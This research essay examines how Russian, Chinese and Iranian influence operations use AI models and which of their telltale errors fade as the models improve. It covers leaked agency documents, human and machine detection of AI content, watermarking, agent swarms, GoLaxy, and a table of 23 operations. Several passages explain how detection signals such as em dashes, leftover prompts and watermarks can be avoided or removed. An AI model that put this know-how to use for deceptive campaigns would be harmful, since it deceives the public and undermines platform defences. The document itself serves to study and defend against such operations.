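Press coverage is a sensible measure of success for some operations. Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, describe an internal report on the pig heads that a team left outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris in September 2025. The report ends with a long list of news articles, because the team wanted coverage. Other reports in the leak claim more than 10 million views for a false story about a villa in Marseille that Armenia's prime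 minister had supposedly bought, and 86 million for one about an apartment in Dubai for Volodymyr Zelensky's mother. The research group gnidaproject, in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, attributes these two reports to Storm-1516 and notes their emphasis on debunks and how far the debunks spread.

### Was the sponsor fooled?

The 2024 leak makes it possible to check whether the agency was deceiving the Presidential Administration. By that autumn, anyone in Moscow could read in the Western press that the agency's results were weak. A sponsor who had believed the agency's figures should have been furious.

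gnidaproject has published eight questions that Sofia Zakharova, an administration official who supervised the work, wanted put to the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, and his associate Nikolay Tupikin. She asked why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings, how a foreign intelligence service had got into the network so easily, and whether either man worked for one. None was about the quality of the work or whether it had any effect. She may have raised those subjects elsewhere, but the agency kept working and was making plans for 2026. The administration probably either knew what it was getting or didn't much mind.

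The sponsor did care about security. By June 2025 a colleague was sending Zakharova detailed updates on measures such as disconnecting the webcams and microphones on office laptops and switching to Russian VPNs. There was another leak anyway, and its chat screenshots appear to come from Zakharova's own account. So even when a sponsor wants a problem fixed, operators may not manage to fix it.

If the administration was getting what it wanted, its goal must have been something other than persuading foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2023 that the Kremlin's information war is best understood through domestic politics and the security of the regime. Laine and colleagues quote a related claim from a leaked message, that the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in, the stronger its image as a global power. A sponsor who wants to strengthen that image needs many campaigns and some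 alarm abroad, so bad grammar hardly matters.

### Does polish pay?

Even a sponsor who wanted to reach foreigners might be right to spend the money on something other than quality. The nearest thing to an experiment is Fish Food, a Rybar-linked operation. Its tweets from a single prompt drew between 57 and more than 150,000 views on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the least viewed, and its account had about 700 times as many followers as the other tweet's account. The remaining factor of three to four could come from the wording, the time of day, X's recommendations or luck.

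Sponsors gain far more from a larger audience than from better editing. Even if proofreading had doubled the views of the weakest tweet, it would have added only 57. Rybar's staff seem to have understood this, since their business plans mostly offered distribution, including running accounts on X and Telegram, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers.

But the tweets can't show how much polish helps, because they all came from the same prompt and were presumably about equally polished. A proper test would vary the quality and keep the audience the same. Clemson's study of DCWeekly came closer. Readers found the site's AI-assisted articles as persuasive as its earlier ones, but the study compared two ways of working, not polished writing with sloppy writing. In June 2025 Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told NPR, speaking of the operations he was describing, that "better tools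 don't necessarily mean better outcomes". Those operations mostly posted comments, though, and good English matters more to an operation that has to get past an editor, as the Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines did.

### Sponsors and managers who ask for more

Some superiors do ask for quality. The Russian-speaking manager behind No Bell sent back edits and detailed feedback on articles about Africa. Somebody corrected the anti-Takaichi hashtag within about three weeks. Dark Clark's operators wrote their internal reports about a front organisation that employed real researchers. According to OpenAI, the contractor behind Data Center Bandwagon, which worked for Chinese provincial governments, listed among its objectives credible, long-lasting accounts that would anticipate platform enforcement. Longevity is a good target because the client can check whether an account still exists.

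Even the Social Design Agency's 2026 plan includes some of this. Its staff were working on concealment for the fake think tank's English site before launching the German, French and Spanish versions. Each month, each site was to publish 50 reworked summaries of other think tanks' reports, but also eight original pieces. The World Center for Strategic Studies, the site Laine and colleagues found in the leak, published analyses without naming authors. That avoids the kind of embarrassment that dead scholars and a food scientist caused the Burke Institute, though it may make readers wonder who works there.

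In most of these cases, somebody outside the operation could reject the work. A newspaper editor can turn down an article, and Facebook can remove an account. Trolling Stone follows the same pattern within a single operation, since its operators removed the long dashes from at least one article but worked to a quota for posts. The Japanese hashtag doesn't fit, because nobody outside could reject it. Whoever corrected it may simply have taken some pride in the work, a motive that arguments about incentives tend to leave out.

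### What crude work can do

In some operations, polishing the content would be a waste of effort. The Chinese user reported that operators had spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service reported such a wave of posts in 2023. Operators also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. In late November 2025, X showed a restriction notice over his account, and a search for his name brought up impostors instead. OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints caused this. If they did, the operators succeeded by triggering an automated moderation system, without having to persuade any readers.

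The user's reports also mention dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up. Grammatical errors in some of the comments wouldn't comfort someone targeted by more than 50 fake accounts with hostile comments and pictures of terrorists, as supposedly happened to one pro-Taiwan X user. Awkward phrasing that points to China might even make the threat more frightening. The unit may therefore have been quite successful at silencing its targets, even though it was failing to get engagement.

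Crude work can also succeed when people want to believe it. Pomerantsev, reviewing Rid's history *Active Measures* for *The Spectator*, says Rid repeatedly found that even shoddy disinformation caught on if it suited its audience. Flooding a discussion with comments is a less convincing excuse for poor work. High Five, which a marketing company in the Philippines ran for a domestic political campaign, aimed to flood Facebook comment sections, but it posted only several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one news post.

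### What would make quality worth buying

Sponsors have more reason to pay for good work when poor work doesn't get published. If editors had checked whether Dr Manuel Godsin existed, No Bell's operators would have had to invest in a better author or give up on newspapers. Platforms create the same pressure when they remove careless accounts quickly, but only if careful accounts last longer, because otherwise the extra care gains the sponsor nothing.

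Quality also matters more when operators have something to lose. An X account with 600,000 followers takes years to build or a lot of money to buy, so posting an obvious fake from it is risky. Operators don't need to protect a website they will abandon after one story. gnidaproject reports that since 2025 Storm-1516 has mostly used a separate throwaway site for each false story, with larger networks for major elections. As long as new sites are cheap, its sponsor has little reason to demand that each one withstand inspection.

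Better measurement would help only if operators couldn't fake the results. One item in the agency's 2026 plan nearly meets that condition. Staff were to "train" six AI platforms on articles they had edited, 500 times a month. The planners still counted this as a task, but an official in Moscow could check the result by asking a chatbot a question in German. Good work would then mean text that gets chatbots to repeat a claim, which may have little to do with how natural the text sounds to a German.

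Getting caught would also have to do more damage. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a Brussels research group, concluded that defenders had weakened Doppelgänger without stopping it, and that each exposure used up their own limited budgets while the operators seemed well funded. Sanctions mostly fall on the staff. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned 49 people who worked for the Social Design Agency, including writers and translators, which may make it harder for the agency to recruit good writers and translators. Rid wants researchers to keep exposing operations but to be sober about their reach. An article that gives the true number of readers is less useful to the agency as an entry in its spreadsheet. Rid also thinks that taking away the operations' infrastructure does more than announcing how dangerous they are.

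Quality can also improve without any of this if it becomes cheap enough. A sponsor who would never pay a native speaker to read 400 comments may still get fluent ones because the model writes fluently. But somebody still has to spend time creating a believable history for a page or a believable career for an invented expert, and an operator with a quota of 20 posts a day will do that only if a superior asks for it.

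## Which errors disappear when the models improve?

A better AI model removes mistakes only from the work that operators give it. A chatbot that writes more idiomatic Japanese can fix an awkward slogan, but it can't change the public record that a Facebook page used to be called "Farmtown5".

### Language errors

Language errors should fall the most. Chinese firms that manage public opinion, for example, have few staff who know foreign languages well, and generative AI makes that matter less (Ohlberg, *Outsourcing Influence*, German Marshall Fund, 2026).

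Machine translation can already fool professionals. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent studies of whether people can tell AI content from human work. In one, 20 university teachers of English had about a 28% chance of correctly identifying a machine translation from English into Arabic, compared with 50% for guessing. In another, 576 Hungarian readers could tell whether a person or a machine had written a story 66% of the time, though they may have noticed the style rather than any errors.

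Language errors will probably last longest in African languages. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that models perform much worse in many of these languages than in English, and that grammatical text can still contain errors about local politics. But a shortage of training data in these languages also weakens the software that platforms use for moderation and detection, so a mistake in Amharic may go uncorrected for years without exposing anyone. Operators can also write in French or English, or hire local people.

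A better model also won't correct text that operators never show it, as seems to have happened with the Burke Institute's Telegram profile.

### AI-looking style

Most readers are already bad at recognising AI text. People did reliably better than chance in only two of the 24 results on text that Ramos compiled. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people judged AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, even though the text came from GPT-3, a 2020 model.

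People who use language models for writing every day are much better at spotting generated text, and can point to the words that gave it away. Their skill matters more to an operator than the average reader's, because one reader in 10,000 can expose an article by recognising it and saying so. But people in experiments are on their guard. In a small study of 21 women chatting online, those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. People scrolling through Facebook comments are usually in the same position as the second group.

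Recent experiments on pictures, voices and video gave people much the same task, which was to judge items one at a time as real or AI-made. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 19 general-purpose AI models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used the kind of photographs people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) tested speech, and *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested short videos of everyday scenes.

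| Study | Material | People's accuracy | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Portraits, real or AI-made in July 2025 | 85% (1,667 people) | 58% to 93%, depending on the model |
| Tan and colleagues | Photographs of damage, receipts and deliveries | 64.8% (136 people) | No real photograph misjudged, but only 5.9% of fakes caught from the hardest generator |
| Müller and Choong | English speech, real or from 138 synthetic-voice systems | 68.7% (1,768 people) | 94.5% |
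| Xue and colleagues | Silent videos from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney | 62.5% (973 people) | Not tested |

How well people detect fakes depends a lot on the generator, which the averages don't show. On pictures from the two strongest of Tan's six generators, people scored 48.5% and 51.0%, about what they would get by guessing. Müller and Choong's listeners caught 75.4% of the fakes from seq2seq, an older kind of voice system, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are among the easiest for an operator to use. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time.

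Müller and Choong repeated a 2021 test and found that people caught fake voices about as often as before (71.2% of the time, against 72.9%). They conclude that listeners haven't become worse at hearing the flaws. That conclusion seems too generous, because listeners now judge real recordings less accurately (64.1%, down from 72.7%), and anyone who calls more recordings fake will catch more fakes by luck. The usual correction is a score called d′, which converts the two success rates to standard deviations and adds them, so that guessing scores 0. On the published averages, d′ fell from about 1.2 in 2021 to about 0.9.

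People did much better on portraits, but the result probably overstates their ability to spot fakes. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports the human half of the comparison. The researchers made the fakes in July 2025 with generators available then. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their 20s to 66% among those in their 60s. Participants on phones, where most people see profile pictures, did 3.65 points worse than those on computers.

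The video result, by contrast, probably understates how well people can spot fakes. Xue and colleagues removed the sound, so participants couldn't notice a flat voice or lips out of sync, two of the flaws in the fake accusation against James Talarico. *Synthetic Realities* (2026) tested 87 people on clips made with Veo 3 and two other systems and found a similar 60%.

The flaws shrink with each generation of models, but only for operators who adopt the new generation. The Talarico videos suggest that Storm-1516 had not adopted it.

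### Leftovers and watermarks

Prompts and other tool leftovers get published because nobody reviews the model's output before it goes on the website. An automated check before publication would catch a prompt in a headline, and it needs to be set up only once. Better models make such checks more reliable because they can detect leftovers by the meaning of a sentence, while a simple filter only matches known phrases.

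Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 X accounts, mostly praising officials in the Trump administration, that used a language model to reword the same message hundreds of times. One account posted an error message saying the model could not complete the request, and Alethea got Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce the same message word for word. The message apologised "for any confusion", so a filter looking for ChatGPT's old "As an AI language model" might well have missed it. The accounts also used the hashtag #Trump2021 and misspelled the name of the press secretary they were praising. Alethea did not link the network to any state.

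Providers add watermarks on purpose, so a better model doesn't remove them. Some are visible, like the DALL-E mark that a pro-Russian campaign in Moldova left on its portraits. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still listed watermarked profile pictures among the common flaws in November 2025. Others are provenance records, which are signed notes attached to a file that give its origin. The main standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. A third kind is a hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or wording, which the provider's software can read.

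A model can watermark its text by secretly dividing its vocabulary in half at each word and slightly preferring one half. In ordinary text, about 50% of the words will be preferred ones. If 130 words in a 200-word passage are preferred, the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in 50,000. In a 20-word comment with the same proportion, 13 out of 20, the odds are about one in eight, which is too high to show that a model wrote it. A watermark of this sort could therefore expose a planted article but not most of the comments that operators post.

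A mark is good evidence when it is there, but its absence means very little, because most genuine photographs carry no provenance record either, and a record can be lost when a website processes an upload. Open-weight models weaken the system further. The provider of a hosted service can mark everything it produces, but whoever runs an open-weight model controls the software around it and can remove any step that adds a mark.

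Those unmarked pictures can also be the hardest to recognise. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 104 adults spotted 63.7% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight model. Tan and colleagues recommend that courts combine provenance records with trained human reviewers and AI screening, because none is reliable enough alone.

### Accounts and secrets

Most errors in account behaviour come from things a language model doesn't produce. In the network Alethea analysed, the company says rewording made the posts harder for its own software to match. But a better model would not have changed the other patterns. Most of the accounts had been created in batches on the same dates and had stolen or duplicate profile pictures. Nearly all of the posts appeared on weekdays, mostly between nine and six Eastern time.

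Automation also caused a mistake that a human team would probably have avoided. After the Justice Department said in July 2025 that it would not release a "client list" of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, a cluster of about 140 accounts that had been demanding the files split, with some defending the decision and others attacking Trump over it. Alethea thinks the model was following the mood of the news rather than a script. A better model might stick to its instructions, but the operators would first have to decide what to tell it to say.

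Security lapses could even become more common as hosted models improve, because operators will be more tempted to use them to write reports. Better open-weight models would tend to reduce these lapses. An operator needs no new skill to switch to one and keep the paperwork private, only a reason to do so, which the user behind the Takaichi status reports apparently lacked.

### What agents could add

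An AI agent is a model with a goal, a memory and tools that can take a series of actions without a person approving each one. Agents might reduce the account-behaviour errors that chatbots don't fix. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of agents that keep lasting identities, vary their tone and timing, and adapt to how people respond. An agent that remembers its invented biography should contradict itself less, and one that reads its drafts should post fewer error messages. Most systems that look for coordination depend on accounts behaving too much alike, so more varied accounts would be harder to detect.

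In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small models on ordinary hardware write political messages in the voice of assigned personas, and used software to grade the results. The persona's description affected the messages more than the choice of model did. The personas were also so consistent that Olejnik thinks investigators could detect them that way.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten had orders to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 imitated real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Nobody told the ten how to cooperate. When they knew only their common goal, 82% of their re-shares went to one another's posts. When they also knew who their teammates were, the figure rose to 96%. Letting them meet regularly to vote on strategy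 did not raise it further (94%).

The ten campaign agents were also easy to pick out. Their posts averaged 0.89 to 0.91 on a similarity scale where 1 means the same content, against about 0.62 for the ordinary agents. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the researchers gave all ten the same task and no reason to look independent. The simulation is also weak evidence about persuasion, because the audience was made up of models too. Those models did not comment more on the campaign's posts when the ten coordinated better.

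In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues arrange AI-enabled operations on a ladder with four levels.

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
2. People direct a set of synthetic personas with different identities.
3. Agents adjust messages and targets to the response, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and divide the work among themselves.

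Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found no clear evidence in October 2026 of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Most of the cases that OpenAI has published belong on the first level. The influence-for-hire business that had Claude decide when each persona should comment or share was on the second level, with some features of the third. Heavy automation is already common outside politics. They cite AI Forensics, which found that what it calls agentic accounts posted over 80% of the AI content in TikTok's top search results.

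### The GoLaxy documents

The boldest claims to have reached the third level come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute under the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, which they later published as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that the company described a system that collects social media posts, builds psychological profiles from them, and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to run personas suited to individual targets. The company had files on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

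Goldstein and Benson believe that the system is already in use. In their essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they call AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated". GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, but after The New York Times asked it for comment, Goldstein saw pages disappear from its website, including a section on its government relationships. Defense One (2025) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control.

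The activity outsiders have seen is much more modest. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts named in the files were at an early stage and did not seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. She also reports that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one GoLaxy described.

That absence is weak evidence because of selection bias, and the company's own complaints are more informative. According to Ohlberg, the documents indicate that GoLaxy struggled to create fake personas on Facebook and was short of money. Companies exaggerate what they can do in order to win customers, but they have little reason to invent difficulties. GoLaxy's difficulty was establishing accounts on a platform that was looking for them, which a more fluent model does not solve.

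### Defenders get better models too

The models that improve operators' pictures also improve the software used to detect them. In June 2026, the best AI models that Kim and colleagues tested were only about as good as people in their 20s and 30s at spotting AI portraits. About four weeks later, OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, against 88.5% for people in their 20s. These were general-purpose models that anybody could use, and they were given four labelled examples and no special training.

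Tan and colleagues' four models did far worse, and caught almost none of the fakes from the hardest generator. One likely reason is that their detectors were about as old as the generators, while Kim's best detectors were a year newer than the portraits they examined. The studies also used different pictures and instructions, so the comparison is rough. If the age of the detectors is the reason, operators who use a new generator can escape detection for some months, but platforms can later scan the pictures already posted with newer detectors. A face that passed as real in 2025 may then be identified as fake.

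Scanning profile pictures with these models produces false alarms. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait in Kim's test, but it also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. If 100 of 10,000 profile pictures were AI-made, Fable 5 would find all 100 and wrongly flag about 2,250 real photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which flagged only about 1.5% of real photographs in the test, would find 87 and wrongly flag about 150. Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the flagged pictures would be real. Changing the labelled examples also changed about a quarter of the models' answers.

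Checking one model's answer against several others wouldn't help much, because Tan and colleagues found that their models tended to make the same mistakes. People made different mistakes, so a human reviewer adds more than another model does.

Such a detector is more useful to platforms when they apply it to groups of accounts. Suppose shared devices or logins already connect ten accounts. If all ten pictures were genuine and the detector's mistakes were independent, the chance of GPT-5.6 Sol flagging eight or more would be less than one in a trillion. The same reasoning made Graphika's eye test so powerful in 2020. The result would show that the pictures were artificial, which is not a crime, and the platform would still need the logins to show who was behind them. Readers who come across the accounts one at a time can't combine the evidence this way, and each face would look plausible to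 them.

Software seems to have less of an advantage over human readers in detecting AI-written text. In a German study that Ramos reviewed, 63 university lecturers and automatic detectors both recognised AI-written academic prose only slightly better than chance. Better AI text may therefore help operators avoid detection by both readers and platforms, at least for a single post. Platforms can still compare what the accounts in a network write, when they write it and where they log in.

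## How fast are Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators learning?

Mistakes that persist when operators use better models are evidence about the operators. Comparing the dated cases helps estimate how fast operators are improving.

### Twenty-three operations in one table

The table covers operations that investigators tie to Russia, China or Iran, or that promote those governments, and that they have dated and described in enough detail to judge. It is far from a full list, since OpenAI alone has exposed 30 operations. These are the coding rules:

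- An operation counts in the year it was active, or in the later year if it ran across two.
- "Yes" means that a source describes at least one mistake of that kind.
- "Yes?" means that the evidence is ambiguous, its date is unclear, or the mistake may not have been avoidable.
- A dash means that nobody has reported such a mistake. There may still have been one.
- Using ChatGPT to write posts does not count as a security lapse. Exposing internal documents, plans or instructions does.
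- "Run by" gives the investigators' best guess, which is rarely certain.

| Operation | Year | State | Run by | Tool leftovers | AI-looking style | Language errors | Account behaviour | Security lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamouflage | 2023 | China | State unit | – | Yes | Yes | Yes? | – |
| Shadow Play | 2023 | China | Unclear | – | Yes | – | Yes? | – |
| Bad Grammar | 2024 | Russia | Unclear | Yes | – | Yes | – | Yes? |
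| Doppelgänger | 2024 | Russia | Contractor | – | Yes? | – | Yes? | Yes? |
| Stop News | 2024 | Russia | Contractor | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Stop News | 2025 | Russia | Contractor | – | Yes? | Yes | – | – |
| CopyCop | 2025 | Russia | Contractor | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Operation Overload | 2025 | Russia | Unclear | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Operation Undercut | 2025 | Russia | Unclear | – | Yes | – | – | – |
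| Fish Food | 2025 | Russia | Contractor | – | – | – | Yes? | Yes |
| No Bell | 2025 | Russia | Unclear | – | – | Yes? | Yes | Yes? |
| Sneer Review | 2025 | China | Unclear | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Nine—emdash Line | 2025 | China | Unclear | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Falsos Amigos | 2025 | China | Unclear | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Anti-Takaichi campaign | 2025 | China | State unit | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
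| Burke Institute | 2026 | Russia | Unclear | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dark Clark | 2026 | Russia | Unclear | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Storm-1516 (Talarico videos) | 2026 | Russia | Unclear | – | Yes | – | Yes? | – |
| Data Center Bandwagon | 2026 | China | Contractor | – | – | Yes? | – | Yes |
| Tech and Tariffs | 2026 | China | State unit | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Spamouflage | 2026 | China | State unit | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
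| Bogus Bylines | 2026 | Iran | Contractor | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Instagram personas | 2026 | Iran | Unclear | – | – | – | – | – |

Of the five kinds of mistake, only AI-looking style clearly became rarer. It appears in 9 of the 15 operations from 2023–25 but in only 1 of the 8 from 2026. If the ten cases were spread at random among the 23 operations, there would be about a 4% chance of one or none falling in 2026. This suggests a real decline, but checking five kinds of mistake raises the odds that at least one would show such a pattern by chance.

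Tool leftovers appeared in 3 of the 15 earlier cases and none of the 8 from 2026, a drop that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Operators may still be leaving them in. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) relies partly on leaked prompts to show that a language model wrote French articles attributed to Storm-1516, although some of the articles could be much older than the study. Account-behaviour errors fell only slightly, from 10 of 15 cases to 5 of 8, while language errors and security lapses appeared in a larger share of the 2026 cases.

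### Correcting for who gets caught

Careless operations are easier to catch, so these shares are too high. The correction is to divide the observed odds of a mistake by how many times likelier investigators are to catch an operation that makes it. For AI-looking style in 2023–25, the observed odds are 9 to 6, or 1.5. If investigators were six times likelier to catch an operation with that style, the true odds would be 0.25, a share of 20%.

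| Kind of mistake | Reported, 2023–25 | Reported, 2026 | Corrected six to one, 2023–25 | Corrected six to one, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool leftovers | 20% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| AI-looking style | 60% | 13% | 20% | 2% |
| Language errors | 33% | 38% | 8% | 9% |
| Account behaviour | 67% | 63% | 25% | 22% |
| Security lapses | 40% | 63% | 10% | 22% |

The true figures probably lie between the reported and corrected ones. The figure for leftovers is zero whatever the ratio, but it comes from only eight operations. Even if 30% of the operations that investigators caught had leftovers, a sample of eight would contain none about 6% of the time.

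The two periods are about a year and a half apart on average, so the reported share of AI-looking style halved roughly every eight months. The six-to-one correction shortens that to about six months. But if the bias disappeared between the two periods, the true share fell only from 20% to 13%, and halving took just over two years. That is unlikely, since OpenAI, which finds operations mainly through their prompts, supplied 8 of the 15 earlier cases and 5 of the 8 later ones. The small number of cases matters about as much, since two more "yes" cells in 2026 would also stretch the halving time to about two years.

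The rise in security lapses may only reflect who was looking, since nearly all the known ones come from OpenAI.

### How long did the long dash last?

Reaction times are a second measure of learning. The long dash is the best case because its history as a sign of AI writing is well documented. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Em Dash* (2025) traces the idea to a Reddit post of 2 October 2024 and says it became popular the following spring. A post on X from 11 February 2025, which recommended the dash as a shortcut for spotting AI text, received more than 11,000 likes. On 22 March an Instagram page mocked a fashion brand for using the "ChatGPT hyphen". By June, Salon's *AI can’t have my em dash* (2025) described rumours of professors accusing students because their essays were too well punctuated. February or March 2025 is a reasonable starting point for measuring how long operators took to react.

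Scammers were the first group that OpenAI caught reacting. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that scam operations, probably in Cambodia, had told ChatGPT to leave out dashes, and that one network had either done so or deleted them by hand. The lag was at most eight months. The best evidence for a state-linked operation is the No Bell article on a Ghanaian news site, which a web archive saved on 11 December 2025 with its dashes missing. That lag was at most about ten months, and could be much shorter because OpenAI does not say when the user first asked for text without dashes.

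Other operators did not react. Nine—emdash Line was a small network, probably Chinese, that posted attacks on Vietnam, the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy movement. OpenAI named it partly after the dashes its operators left in. They also used stock photographs as profile pictures and kept the default account names. In August 2025, after OpenAI had banned the operators from ChatGPT, the Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found some of the accounts still posting.

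Removing em dashes from ChatGPT's text used to take more effort. One Reddit user complained in November 2024 that ChatGPT kept using them even when told not to, and 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced only in November 2025 that the model would respect such requests. Before then, an operator who wanted text without em dashes often had to read and edit it, which counts as operator learning. Since then a single instruction has been enough, so the absence of em dashes is very weak evidence of who wrote a text.

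By then, long dashes were becoming a less useful sign of AI-written text anyway. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that they became more than twice as frequent in US congressional press releases in 2025. The researchers call this result exploratory because the study failed one of the checks they had set in advance. A reader who sees long dashes in a senator's press release has less reason to suspect them in a comment.

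### Other reaction times

OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) came out on 9 October, when the Stop News operation was illustrating its articles with cartoonish AI pictures. In June 2025 the French agency VIGINUM judged that Stop News's use of AI images had fallen drastically since the OpenAI and Meta reports. OpenAI had cut the operators off from its image generator, so they may not have had much choice. But other generators were available, and by January 2025 the operators had an AI newsreader on TikTok, whose appearance they changed repeatedly over the next six months.

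| Mistake | When it was exposed or in use | First sign of a change | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong author on a Burke Institute article | 25 August 2026 | 27 August 2026 at the latest | Two days or less |
| Unidiomatic Japanese hashtag | In use from 27 October 2025 at the latest | 18 November 2025 | About three weeks |
| Stop News's cartoonish images | October 2024 | June 2025 at the latest | Eight months or less |
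| Long dashes (No Bell) | February–March 2025 | December 2025 at the latest | Ten months or less |
| Internal reports given to ChatGPT | May 2024 | None by October 2026 | More than 28 months |

The Japanese figure of three weeks could be shorter. The YouTube channel was still using the old hashtag on 6 November, so its operators may have changed their minds within 12 days. But whoever ran the X account that posted the old version on 19 November had not heard about the correction, so three weeks is too short for the operation as a whole.

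The quickest changes were again those one person could make. The table probably makes operators look quicker than they are, because outsiders can only date reactions that happened.

### Doubling times on X

Among the accounts that Two Six Technologies tracked on X, the share of pro-Russian original posts with an image more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2026, a doubling time of at most a year. The share for pro-Chinese accounts doubled, so its doubling time was about two years. The median pro-Russian account went from two languages to six, a doubling time of about 15 months. If the first and last samples were 18 months apart rather than two years, the two Russian doubling times would be about 9 and 11 months.

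These rates measure changes in what operators do, which is weaker evidence of skill because an account can post in six languages and write badly in all of them. The trend also can't last, because no share can exceed 100% and an account that doubled its languages every 15 months would be posting in 24 by mid-2028.

The image figure may also depend on very few people. Two Six reports that a small group of pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers, about 15 accounts each year, produces much of the original content that the rest of the network spreads. In 2026, 72% of their posts were original, compared with 10% for the whole set. If those operators started adding pictures, the image figure would rise even if thousands of others learned nothing. Engagement would be a better measure of skill, and it stayed flat for the typical account.

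The rise in the number of languages is a little more informative about the operators. Chatbots could already translate well in 2024, when the median account used two languages, so better models can't explain much of the rise. Operators probably took a year or two to make full use of a tool they already had.

### Russia, China and Iran

Russia's operations vary too much for a national average to mean much. In October 2026 alone they ranged from Dark Clark's staffed research centre to Storm-1516's clumsy Talarico videos. There is no sign that the clumsy Russian teams of 2024 became the skilled ones of 2026, who seem to be different people.

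Stop News is the only Russian operation that appears twice in the table, so it shows what one team learned in a year. By 2025 its operators had a set process for making videos. They had ChatGPT write a Russian script, split it into two-sentence pieces, asked for a video prompt for each piece, and then had the whole script translated into French. One finished video had a caption that read "ces" (these) instead of "ses" (his or her), an error that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI thinks somebody transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French checked it.

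The operation drew a small audience despite the improvement. Its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most viewed TikTok video had 63,300 views. OpenAI also lowered its rating of the operation from Category Three to Two, because the British websites that had seemed to be its partners probably were not. Operators had apparently used technical flaws in those sites to add their own pages. OpenAI had missed this in 2024, so at least some of the apparent learning between two reports comes from investigators finding what they had previously missed.

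China's operations have the most consistent weakness. Eight of the nine show errors in account behaviour, compared with six of the 12 Russian ones. Spamouflage made language errors in both 2023 and 2026, although by 2026 it was using older accounts with some history. Nine—emdash Line and Tech and Tariffs may also be linked, because an X account in the Tech and Tariffs cluster shared images of the Philippine president that Nine—emdash Line accounts had also used. OpenAI says this is not enough to prove a connection. If the same people ran both, they went from default account names to accounts with hardly any followers or posts, which is little progress.

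The table has only two rows for Iran, both from 2026, so they can't show a rate of learning. The available comparison is between an Iranian operation that wrote "U.S. navay" in 2020 and one whose work editors were publishing from July 2025. That is a large change in about five years, but the second operation used ChatGPT to refine its English. The Iranian Instagram network is the only operation in the table with no reported mistake, although Meta still caught it.

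### State units and contractors

The table can't show whether contractors learn faster than state units. All four operations run by state units are Chinese, and six of the seven run by contractors are Russian or Iranian, so any difference between the two types could just as well be a difference between countries.

Within China, the contractor behind Data Center Bandwagon was more inventive than the police-linked operators of Tech and Tariffs, who mostly used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments. The contractor's staff posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks, and had ChatGPT write messages urging a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. If that had worked, a real person with an existing audience would have spread their message. They also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms.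 But the contractor's posts did no better than those of the police-linked operators, and OpenAI put both clusters in Category One.

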